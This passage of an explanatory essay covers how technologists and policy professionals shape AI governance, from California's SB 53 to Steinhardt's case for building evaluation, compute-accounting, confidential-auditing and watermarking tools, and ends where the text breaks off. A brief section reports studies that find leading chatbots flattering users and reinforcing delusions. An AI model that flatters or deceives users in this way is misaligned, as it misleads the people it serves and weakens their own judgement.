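# How technologists and policy professionals divide the work of influencing AI governance

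## Who tries to shape AI policy, and what each of them does

AI governance means the laws, incentives, standards and oversight that constrain how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It includes statutes, agency rules and fines, as in other areas of public policy, as well as technical standards, agreements between governments and developers, and promises that companies publish about their own conduct.

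The people who try to influence AI policy come from different lines of work. A technologist is someone whose main skill is building or studying AI or other software, whoever employs them. A policy professional is someone whose main job is to make, analyse or influence public policy. Some people are both, and much of the disagreement is about whether more technologists should move into policy work and what they should do there.

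### The stages of policymaking

Policy usually passes through five stages, though not always in order. During agenda setting, officials come to feel they have to address a problem, perhaps because of an accident, a campaign or a scientific warning. Drafting turns the concern into text. Adoption covers the hearings, amendments and votes, and then the signature or veto of a governor or president. Statutes tend to leave a lot open, so in the fourth stage agencies and standards bodies write detailed rules on which models the law covers, which tests a developer has to run and what goes into a report. Enforcement means checking whether companies comply and penalising those that don't.

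Fewer people can influence a policy as it develops. Anyone can publish a warning while the agenda is still open. Once a committee is weighing amendments, influence belongs mostly to people the bill's author is willing to talk to. Fewer still can influence the detailed rules, because a useful comment on them takes technical knowledge and many paid hours.

### The roles

| Role | Who pays | Main work | Best access |
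|---|---|---|---|
| Technologist in an AI company | The company | Builds and tests models, and helps write the company's safety practices | Before a bill exists, and when agencies need technical detail |
| Company lobbyist | A company or trade association, sometimes through an outside firm | Presses the client's interests on officials | Drafting, adoption and detailed rules |
| Nonprofit advocate | Mostly foundations and other donors | Persuades officials or the public to adopt a particular policy | Agenda setting through adoption |
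| Policy researcher | A university or think tank, often with grants | Analyses problems and options | Agenda setting and drafting, especially at an official's request |
| Technologist in an advocacy group | The same donors as the advocates | Supplies data, tools and technical judgement to colleagues | Wherever the group already has access |
| Legislator or legislative staffer | Taxpayers | Writes, amends and votes on bills | Drafting and adoption |
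| Industry-facing official | Taxpayers | Deals with AI companies, for example by testing models or agreeing standards | Detailed rules and enforcement |

A lobbyist is an advocate whom a client or employer pays to press its interests on officials, and who in many places has to register. The boundaries between the other roles are loose too. In *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025) use "technologist" for anyone from a software developer to a technology policy lobbyist, and observe that one person at a nonprofit often does several of these jobs.

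Legislators rely heavily on outsiders. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) reports on questionnaires sent to 12 senior decision-makers in North America and Europe. One of them, a senator and former entrepreneur, wrote that his work covers so many issues that he could not grasp the important nuances without interest groups. He checks their claims himself and asks each group who disagrees with it. If a major objection then turns up that the group never raised, he tells the group that he will discount its view. This is one anonymous respondent's account of his own habits, but a lawmaker who works this way wants advisers to describe opposing views fairly.

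### Technologists inside advocacy groups

Of the roles in the table, staff technologist at an advocacy group is probably the least familiar. In 2016, five foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, set up $18 million in grants for this kind of work, known as "public interest technology." Knodel and colleagues attribute the term's growing use largely to foundation grants like these.

*Beyond Big Tech* (Chambers, 2025) gives the closest look at the job of a technologist in advocacy. Chambers invited 54 people and interviewed 23, all based in the United States, between March and October 2024. Each had used technical skills while working for an advocacy organisation, nearly always a nonprofit. She found them through her own contacts, the staff lists of well-known nonprofits, mailing lists and a LinkedIn post, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Only six worked mainly on technology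 and digital rights. The rest worked on issues such as elections, criminal law and reproductive rights, so the study is about technologists in advocacy generally and only partly about AI policy.

Chambers describes four patterns, which she calls translating, interrogating, introspecting and trailblazing. More than half of the interviewees saw themselves as translators between technical and political colleagues. They trimmed over-broad requests for tools, explained why one of two similar-looking features can cost far more than the other, and reassured colleagues whom the jargon had scared off. "This is 99 percent an issue you absolutely understand," one senior civil rights advocate tells them. "Interrogating" covers their resistance to hype, which often meant talking their own organisations out of an AI project. "Introspecting" means regularly asking whether the job does any good. "Trailblazing"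 refers to the lack of a career path. Only three of the 23 had entered through a formal programme such as Code for America, and the work generally pays less than a technology company would.

Several interviewees were the only technical person where they worked, or one of two. One warned that a technologist hired without a team or a plan ends up feeling like "an appendage". Earlier research that Knodel and colleagues review describes two opposite mistakes. Some employers expect their one technologist to do everything from IT support to software design, while others confine technologists to answering technical questions and make policy decisions without them.

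Chambers cites five interviewees from progressive organisations who said they had helped to pass or stop state legislation. She relied on their own accounts and did not try to establish what would have happened without their involvement.

### How California passed SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, involved nearly every role in the table. The Act grew out of an earlier attempt to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

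That attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, a way to shut the model down, and outside auditors, and a new state board would have overseen the rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the nonprofits Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. The trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first objected to key provisions, then helped reshape the text, and its chief executive cautiously supported the bill in the end, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy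 Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. So he turned to academics: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group circulated a draft report in March 2025. Twenty-four named experts in computing, law and policy reviewed the draft, and the group finished the report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no bill. Under these principles, companies should publish more about their safety practices, outsiders should be able to check the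 claims, employees who report dangers should have legal protection, and the state should collect reports of incidents.

Wiener had meanwhile started again with a smaller bill. The first version of SB 53 included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* lists no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0. After that vote, once the academics had reported, Wiener added disclosure requirements based on their recommendations. He called the new text "a working draft" and asked for comments, as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

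That summer, the advocates worked mostly on persuading people and keeping their coalition together. Encode, a youth-led group, sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Encode (2025) and its allies wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 7, and Encode brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento to meet legislators. More than fifty organisations eventually registered support, including labour unions, parents' groups and AI research groups such as Redwood Research. Individual technologists also gave public support. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

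AI companies disagreed over the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the US centre that tests AI models. Anthropic, by contrast, became the first large AI company to back the bill, KQED reported.

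Other big developers appear to let their associations speak for them. At the Assembly hearing on September 11, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Four business associations had just spoken against the bill. One was Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A representative of an outside firm voiced Anthropic's support.

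By then the bill had shrunk. Wiener told the committee that the latest amendments came out of intensive work with interested parties, including the governor's administration. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff listed what had changed in order to meet opponents' concerns:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
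- The revenue at which the full duties apply rose from $100 million a year to $500 million.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will send the Legislature recommendations instead.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which leaves out external auditors and testers.

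The academics' report gave both sides a common text to cite, and business associations quoted it to oppose the revenue threshold. But it did not determine what stayed in the bill. The audit provision was removed even though the academics had stressed independent evaluation. Newsom arguably had more leverage than any other person, since he vetoed the first bill, requested the report, and had staff who helped negotiate the final terms.

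The committee approved the bill 12–1. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on September 13, a vote recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The three academics welcomed the law in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that says which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Several companies already published such frameworks voluntarily.

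Officials took over the work after the law was signed. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of some state duties if the federal standard is at least as strict. This provision is a narrower version of part of what OpenAI requested in its letter, but it is unclear whether the letter influenced it.

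### Where should a builder spend the next year?

A person able to build AI systems could have joined this effort by testing models inside a company, reviewing the academics' draft, working for Encode, advising Wiener, or reading incident reports for the state. There are six main answers to the question of whether such a person should spend the next year building, advising, campaigning or governing.

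- Technologists should build the tests and tools that make rules workable, because officials can't enforce a requirement that nobody knows how to check.
- They should take part in policy themselves, because the people writing the rules need colleagues who understand the technology.
- More people should become advocates, because the scarce ingredient is political will, the readiness of those who make and enforce policy to act at some cost to themselves.
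- Effort should go through industry-facing officials, because they deal with the companies directly and turn general aims into specific demands.
- Governments should keep builders at a distance, because builders' advice will tend to favour their employers.
- Technologists should build systems that bypass government, because working technology can change what people do without waiting for a law.

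## The case for technologists building tools that make regulation possible

Jacob Steinhardt makes the fullest argument for building these tools. He is an assistant professor at Berkeley and the founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that develops tools for understanding AI models (MATS, *Jacob Steinhardt*). In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt (2026) addresses people with strong technical skills who care about governance and wonder how to spend their time, and he thinks the usual answers are mistaken.

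Some technologists do safety research inside an AI company. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't change the company's incentives. Its leaders decide how much safety work gets done, and they respond to commercial pressure and competition. Others go into politics by taking a policy job, funding advocacy or lobbying. He argues that they give up their main comparative advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field where progress is hard. He would rather they built technology that changes what people know about AI systems, what companies gain by behaving well, and the cost of oversight.

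His objection to company work is weaker than he suggests. He himself argues that cheap technology changes behaviour without anyone having to win a political fight, and a safety method developed inside a company can become cheap and spread in the same way. Methodical sceptics and enthusiasts both seem to accept a narrower objection, that a company has little commercial reason to build tools that make its own conduct easier for outsiders to check.

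### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other valuable work to do it than someone else would, even if that other person does every task better. Suppose Ana, an engineer, could produce either 12 testing tools or 12 policy briefs in a year, and Ben, a policy analyst, could produce either 2 tools or 8 briefs. Ana is better at both tasks, but she gives up only one brief for each tool she builds, while Ben gives up four, so Ana should do most of the building.

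| How they spend the year | Tools | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives half the year to each task | 7 | 10 |
| Ben only writes; Ana builds for ten months and writes for two | 10 | 10 |

Dividing the work differently produces three more tools without reducing the number of briefs. Ana still spends two months writing, so even this simplified example doesn't show that engineers should stay out of policy entirely.

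The example also assumes that Ana and Ben can trade, as they would in an ordinary market. No such market links engineers to legislators, so someone has to find out what officials want and tell the engineers. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, describes how this might go for a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing. Engineers propose ways of counting the computing that goes into a model. Officials review the options, realise they want to cover only a handful of models, and send the engineers back to work. If that exchange needs people who understand both sides, a strict division of labour will hinder it. Steinhardt himself says the work takes a rare mix of technical skill and feel for governance.

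Both outputs also have to be useful. If officials already have more testing tools than they will ever use, Ana's three extra tools would be no use, and she should write briefs or campaign instead. The numbers are also based on fixed skills, but Ana might write far better briefs after a year in a senator's office. Someone choosing a career should consider what they could become good at as well as what they are good at now.

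Steinhardt's separate point about crowding concerns how much one more person adds. It could hold for lobbyists in general but not for engineers who can explain a model to a committee. He doesn't estimate how much one more of either would add.

### Measurement and lower cost

Steinhardt's case rests on two mechanisms, one of which is measurement. It can show people where a problem is heading, embarrass or reward particular companies, and give regulators something they can enforce. His examples include satellite images that trace methane leaks to individual oil and gas sites, and the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive in place. The dynamometer gave American regulators repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency, which he says made fuel economy standards possible.

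Once solar power is cheaper than coal, companies build it without being forced to. Falling costs can also reduce the trade-off between two things people want, as electric cars did with convenient transport and lower emissions. In Steinhardt's account, pasteurisation followed a similar path: subsidised milk depots proved that there was a market, commercial investment brought the price down, and mandatory standards came later.

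He thinks some measurement already helps people see where AI is heading. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and the research group Epoch AI tracks the computing used to train AI models. Most of the other tools on his list were still missing or immature when he wrote in February 2026.

**Public behaviour metrics** would score every company's model on conversations that tempt it to deceive or flatter its user. Researchers would write the conversations and publish the scores whenever a new model came out. Companies already boast about their places on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and Steinhardt expects them to compete over behaviour as well. Academics have begun to produce the measurements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users'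 actions 49% more often than humans did.

Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface. But results differed greatly between that interface and the API, the software connection that automated tests normally use. An inexpensive league table that relied on the API could therefore give a wrong picture of the product people talk to.

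**Standard evaluation suites** would specify the tasks, scoring, number of attempts and permitted tools, so that different people could run the same test and compare results. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and Steinhardt sees similar expectations in California's SB 53. Without shared suites, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. Bucknall says progress is slow because a test may not measure what its designers think it does, results can change with the model version or even the hardware, and the repeated runs needed for statistical confidence cost money.

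**Compute accounting** means counting the operations that go into training a model. The arithmetic is easy. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs just over 10²⁵ operations. Above 10²⁵, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Agreeing on what belongs in the total, such as abandoned training runs or the computing used to generate training data, is harder, and checking a company's figure from outside is harder still.

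**Cheaper evaluation** means reducing the labour involved. METR often spends person-months on a single evaluation suite, because people have to do the tasks themselves for comparison, run many trials and read through the results to see why an agent failed. Transluce's Docent software speeds up the reading, and Steinhardt reports that costs have fallen as more people use it. Transluce is also training specialised models to test other models and answer questions about them, according to its *Research*.

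Lower compliance costs could even bring a law into force. In a conversation published by Lawfare, the participants discuss "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once cheap tools for complying with it exist. They also discuss an objection based on Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people learn to satisfy the measure and neglect what it stood for. A company that automates its compliance could get excellent scores without changing its model much.

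### How confidential auditing works

An auditor may need a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Companies are reluctant to hand these over because anyone who copies them has the model. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them in advance can train its model on them. Steinhardt hopes that technology can ease both problems.

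One approach uses a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. An audit could run like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a testing program, and both inspect it.
2. The program starts inside the enclave, and the company loads its model in encrypted form.
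3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and the model, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Engineers call this attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the test questions in encrypted form.
5. The enclave releases the agreed results, and nothing else.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that runs on Amazon's enclaves. The prototype produced the expected benchmark results, but it cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models.

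Newer hardware should narrow that gap, though researchers differ on how far it already has. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) points to recent Nvidia, Intel and AMD products that let the protected area cover the whole process of running a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most such systems still depend on ordinary processors, which makes them practical for smaller models but not yet for the largest. Commercial use has already started. Microsoft runs a language model service inside protected virtual machines and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved, and Anthropic has published its own design, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Running a model confidentially therefore looks close to routine for some uses, but auditing a frontier model this way remains unproven.

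Enclaves have limits that better chips won't remove. Attestation can establish which model was tested, but customers may be using a different one unless the company attests that model too. An enclave also doesn't fix a bad test. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an observer may be able to infer some of a model's text from how long it takes to produce each piece.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the reliance on special hardware. A company would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes its weights or training data without revealing them. It could later prove mathematically that, for example, the sealed model earned a reported score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. However, producing such a proof takes much more computing than the original calculation, and large models are already expensive to run.

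Some auditors are getting access by agreement. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week arrangement in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. This requires trust, a contract and OpenAI's consent rather than new cryptography.

### The wider field

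Steinhardt's proposals continue a line of work that others began. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) urged engineers to make AI rules enforceable, for instance with devices on network switches that could identify very large training runs. It cited an estimate that only 8 to 15 people worked full-time on technical governance focused on large-scale AI risks. The field has grown since. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim put attendance at a technical AI policy conference at 200 or 300, though many attendees probably don't work in the field full-time.

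Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that help people decide on, apply or enforce rules for AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) named the field and sorted its problems by capacity, meaning what someone wants to be able to do, and by target, meaning the part of AI development or use it applies to. The table gives an example from most combinations.

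| Capacity | Data | Computing | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful or unlicensed training data | Tell AI training from other work | Make evaluations reliable and cheap | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study private datasets | Give researchers computing resources | Let third parties examine models | Let researchers study usage logs |
| Verification | Confirm what a model trained on | Confirm where chips are and what they run | Confirm claims about a model | Make audits verifiable |
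| Security | Prevent extraction of training data | Make hardware hard to tamper with | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on a system |

Two more capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalisation means turning a goal or legal requirement into a technical procedure, and ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI development and its effects change over time.

The map makes it easier to see how the tools depend on one another. Compute accounting, for example, needs a way to tell training from other work. Cloud providers already collect data that might help, but a customer could disguise a large training run by splitting it among several accounts. The same researchers warn against expecting technical fixes for problems that are partly about values, and warn that some tools could do harm. Hardware that reveals a secret training run could also help someone spy on people using chips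 for legitimate purposes.

### Watermarking: a rule that arrived before its tool

In *Position* (2024), Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the techniques then available, and found repeated gaps. For example, governments wanted reports on large training runs, though nobody could verify those reports. They also wanted evaluations that nobody knew how to perform comprehensively and reliably.

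Watermarking illustrates the problem. A watermark is a signal that people don't notice but a detector can find. In one common method for text, software uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves and nudges the model towards the favoured half. In ordinary text, about half the words would be favoured. If 130 words in a 200-word passage are favoured, this is very unlikely to be chance. But an ordinary 20-word passage reaches the same proportion, 13 favoured words, about one time in eight. Rewording also weakens the signal by replacing many of the favoured words.

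The EU's 2024 AI Act nonetheless requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect it. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. In May 2025, Bucknall still called watermarking's technical foundations "shaky" and wondered what purpose it would serve for text, which anyone can rephrase.

By June 2026 there was at least a workable compromise. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) states that no single technique is good enough for most content. Companies that sign it agree to combine digitally signed information attached to the file with a watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry attached information, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Because watermarks in text are less reliable, companies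 may restrict their detection tools to verified experts.

The underlying duty took effect on August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market have until December 2, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). Signatories have until February 2027 to make their watermark detection work across companies, but the standards for doing so don't exist yet.

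This history supports Steinhardt only in part. Lawmakers required a watermark before a good one existed, so the missing tool didn't hold up the law. But engineers strongly influenced what the law came to mean in practice. And since the duty extends as far as is technically feasible, a better watermark could increase companies' obligations without another vote.

### Who pays the toolmakers?

Steinhardt's advice would benefit his own organisation, Transluce. He is open about this, using the lab's work as an example and listing it among the places readers could join. Still, being a founder may well make it easier for him to accept his claim that building these tools is currently the most valuable thing a skilled technologist can do. He supports the claim with historical examples but doesn't estimate what the alternatives would achieve.

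The conflict of interest matters more when Transluce reports on a company's models, since outsiders may lack the access to repeat its work. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the lab's 2025 revenue came as unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6% came as unrestricted donations from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. That is better than being paid by a developer, but more than a third of the lab's revenue still came from employees of two leading developers.

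Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many AI evaluators share funders and personnel with one another and with the AI industry. He mentions a METR board member who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

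Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a December 2025 standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Evaluators may know best what such a standard should contain, but a public body with no stake in their reputation would judge their independence more convincingly.

### Who will use the tools?

Tools also only help if someone is willing to use them. Steinhardt answers that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI, so political will isn't the only bottleneck. Many advocates think it is the main one, and the removal of independent audits from SB 53 gives them some support. Cheap, confidential auditing would have weakened any objection based on cost or trade secrets, but it wouldn't have persuaded a company that didn't want auditors at all.

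A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay suggested that tools can create some of the political will needed to use them, since officials are readier to act when action is easy and has few side effects. This is plausible, but it applies to some of his tools more than others. A league table of model behaviour can work without officials if customers or journalists care about the scores. Compute accounting does little until a government or an agreement between companies sets a limit. Confidential auditing works only if the company agrees to it or the law requires it.

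Readers of the 2022 article raised the same issue. A software engineer who had moved into policy asked who would use the proposed tools and how they would do so responsibly. Another reader noted that new monitoring technology has often made arms control agreements possible, but also passed on a cautionary story from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty negotiations, in which engineers designing the monitoring system pursued more precision than the governments politically needed. This delayed the talks and let the treaty's opponents argue that its guarantees weren't good enough.

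## The case for technologists taking part in policy themselves

The case for technologists doing policy work themselves is roughly that a person who understands both officials and builders doesn't need someone else to explain one to the other. For example, engineers who had followed the politics of the test ban talks more closely might have known when their monitoring system was good enough. Some technologists advise officials alongside a research job. Others change careers, and a growing number stay at an AI company and put pressure on its management.

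### Advising part-time

In December 2018 Ed Felten, a Princeton professor of computer science and public affairs, told researchers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that they had a duty to take part in public life. According to the Royal Society's (2018) summary of his advice, he warned researchers against seeing themselves simply as suppliers of scientific truth, because a useful contribution takes account of what officials have already heard and what they want. He advised those who wanted direct influence over policy to become advisers or civil servants. He also wanted careers that let people move between research and policy and get credit for both.

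Duty is a different kind of reason from Steinhardt's comparative advantage, because people can have a duty to do something they aren't especially good at, such as jury service. But nobody summons individual researchers the way a court summons jurors. If the duty falls on the whole field, volunteers fulfil it and publish less than their colleagues, which is presumably why Felten asked for careers that reward policy work.

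Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, wrote in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024 that most of their contact with policymakers had no visible effect. They found it worth continuing because the effects it did have were much bigger than anything they could achieve through academic work.

Suppose a month of policy work has a one in twenty chance of mattering, and the same month would otherwise produce one paper. To be the better use of the time, the policy work has to matter more than twenty times as much as the paper when it succeeds. Some of it may well do so. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that policy influence usually comes without attribution and can take longer to appear. This makes both the odds and the payoff hard to estimate, so their conclusion is a judgement based on experience rather than measurement.

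Their work with colleagues at Stanford and MIT shows what a technologist can add. They listed 100 facts that a developer could disclose about its models and checked them against six government proposals and voluntary codes. Together, the six required 43 of these facts, and the EU's AI Act required 30. The requirements often didn't specify how precisely a company should report a number or what standard it should follow when reporting evaluations. An engineer would quickly notice such gaps, which a legislator might miss.

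Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the common view that governments are hopeless at technology. They argue that politicians don't need deep technical knowledge, because staff and agencies handle the details, as they do in health or nuclear policy. This slightly weakens their case for technologists taking part in policy, since an outside academic adds less where the government already has experts. They answer that agencies have some experts but not enough.

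Narayanan later joined 19 co-authors, including the three academics who led the California report, in writing *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* for the journal *Science* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025). They argue that officials need credible evidence that they can act on. They recommend studying marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. For biological weapons, this means asking how much a model helps someone who already has the internet, and looking at other places to intervene, such as the companies that sell the biological materials.

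They would also like scientists to state jointly what they agree on and what remains uncertain, as climate scientists do. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, by 96 experts, is an early attempt. Another suggestion is to agree in advance how to respond if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still work together.

Bommasani and his co-authors acknowledge that AI researchers disagree even about what would count as credible evidence that the most advanced models make bioweapons easier to develop. They also acknowledge that calls for evidence can delay action, as when tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubt. A researcher who is careful about uncertainty could unintentionally help people who want no rules at all. Academic advisers may also have commercial interests. Several of the 20 co-authors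 disclosed company roles, including part-time work at Meta and the executive chairmanship of Databricks, a data and AI company.

### Fellowships

Taking a government job is harder than Felten's advice suggests. Founders Pledge's donor assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, describes government hiring as slow and hard to navigate, with much lower pay for technologists than in the private sector. Fellowships help people get past these obstacles. TechCongress places technologists in the US Congress as advisers, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Talos runs a similar AI policy fellowship in Europe. Some government testing bodies recruit engineers directly.

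The American programmes publish figures on their own results. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* gives the fellowship's running total, and TechCongress has separately reported how many fellows stayed in Congress. Horizon's figures come from a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, and a Binghamton University recruitment notice, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026).

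| | TechCongress | Horizon Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed | Nearly 140 since 2015 | More than 80 since 2022 |
| 2026 group | 15 | 35 |
| What they did next | Of the first 123, 30 became full-time congressional staff | Over 90% of alumni took full-time policy or government jobs |

The last row doesn't show that Horizon does better, because TechCongress counted only people who stayed in Congress, about a quarter, while Horizon counted any full-time job in policy or government. Not all of these people are AI engineers. Khan, who manages recruitment at TechCongress, writes that its early selectors simply looked for scientific or technical backgrounds. The programme has since accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers, and now recruits for subjects such as energy permitting and benefits delivery.

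Placement figures show that technologists want these jobs and that offices will take them, but not whether their work changed any law. Founders Pledge calls Horizon one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field, but bases this on its placements, team and network. A proper evaluation might compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, then look at what the fellows' offices did. The career figures are also hard to interpret without such a comparison, because people who apply for a policy fellowship might have taken policy jobs anyway.

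The fellowships may also give their funders influence over policy, because a donor who pays for the programme that selects and trains congressional advisers can affect which experts lawmakers hear from without lobbying for a bill. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon, drawn from US tax filings for 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. More than half of the money came through three charities that manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings don't identify who chose those grants.

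Defenders can reply that the lawmaker still decides how to vote, and that an office without technical staff would rely more on company lobbyists, who also answer to the people paying them. This is a good reason to have fellows, but a weaker reason not to worry about who funds them. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by naming the donors behind the accounts.

### Running for office

Before becoming a New York State Assembly member, Alex Bores was an engineer at Palantir, a data analytics company. He has said he left over the company's work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). In the Assembly, he co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late 2025. According to Gioino's *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (2026), passing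 the law took a coalition of 55 organisations.

Bores then ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reports that a political committee linked to OpenAI spent roughly $8 million against him, while groups linked to Anthropic and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen together spent around $18 million in his favour. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, with 35% of the vote to 39% for Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

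More AI money supported Bores than opposed him, so it doesn't fully explain his defeat. Lasher also had the endorsements of Hochul and the departing congressman, and promised not to take his cues from either AI company on protecting children. Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. He may be right even if the advertisements didn't cause his defeat, because few state legislators could count on $18 million in supportive spending.

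Bores's legislative record is more encouraging for technologists than his election result, but California passed a similar law under Scott Wiener, a lawyer, so passing one evidently doesn't require an engineer in the legislature. In September 2026 Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that had already raised $10 million. It plans to work through organisations already active in 11 battleground states to help advocacy groups trusted by Democrats develop their own AI agendas.

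### Pressure from inside AI companies

Technologists who keep their jobs may have another source of influence. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that technical staff hold unusual power because few people can replace them. He quotes an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though he adds that the number has grown. Losing them can be fatal to a lab. By acting together, technical staff could demand an elected seat on the company's board, a formal council to advise executives, or a say in how the company tests its models.

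The essay, written as Donald Trump's second term began, also describes the limits of this power. Executives control the enormous budgets for training models, a single employee probably can't stop a release, and companies will replace anyone who resigns. Staff also don't necessarily use their power to restrain a company. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave together, and he got his job back.

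Three campaigns in 2026 give a better idea of what staff can win.

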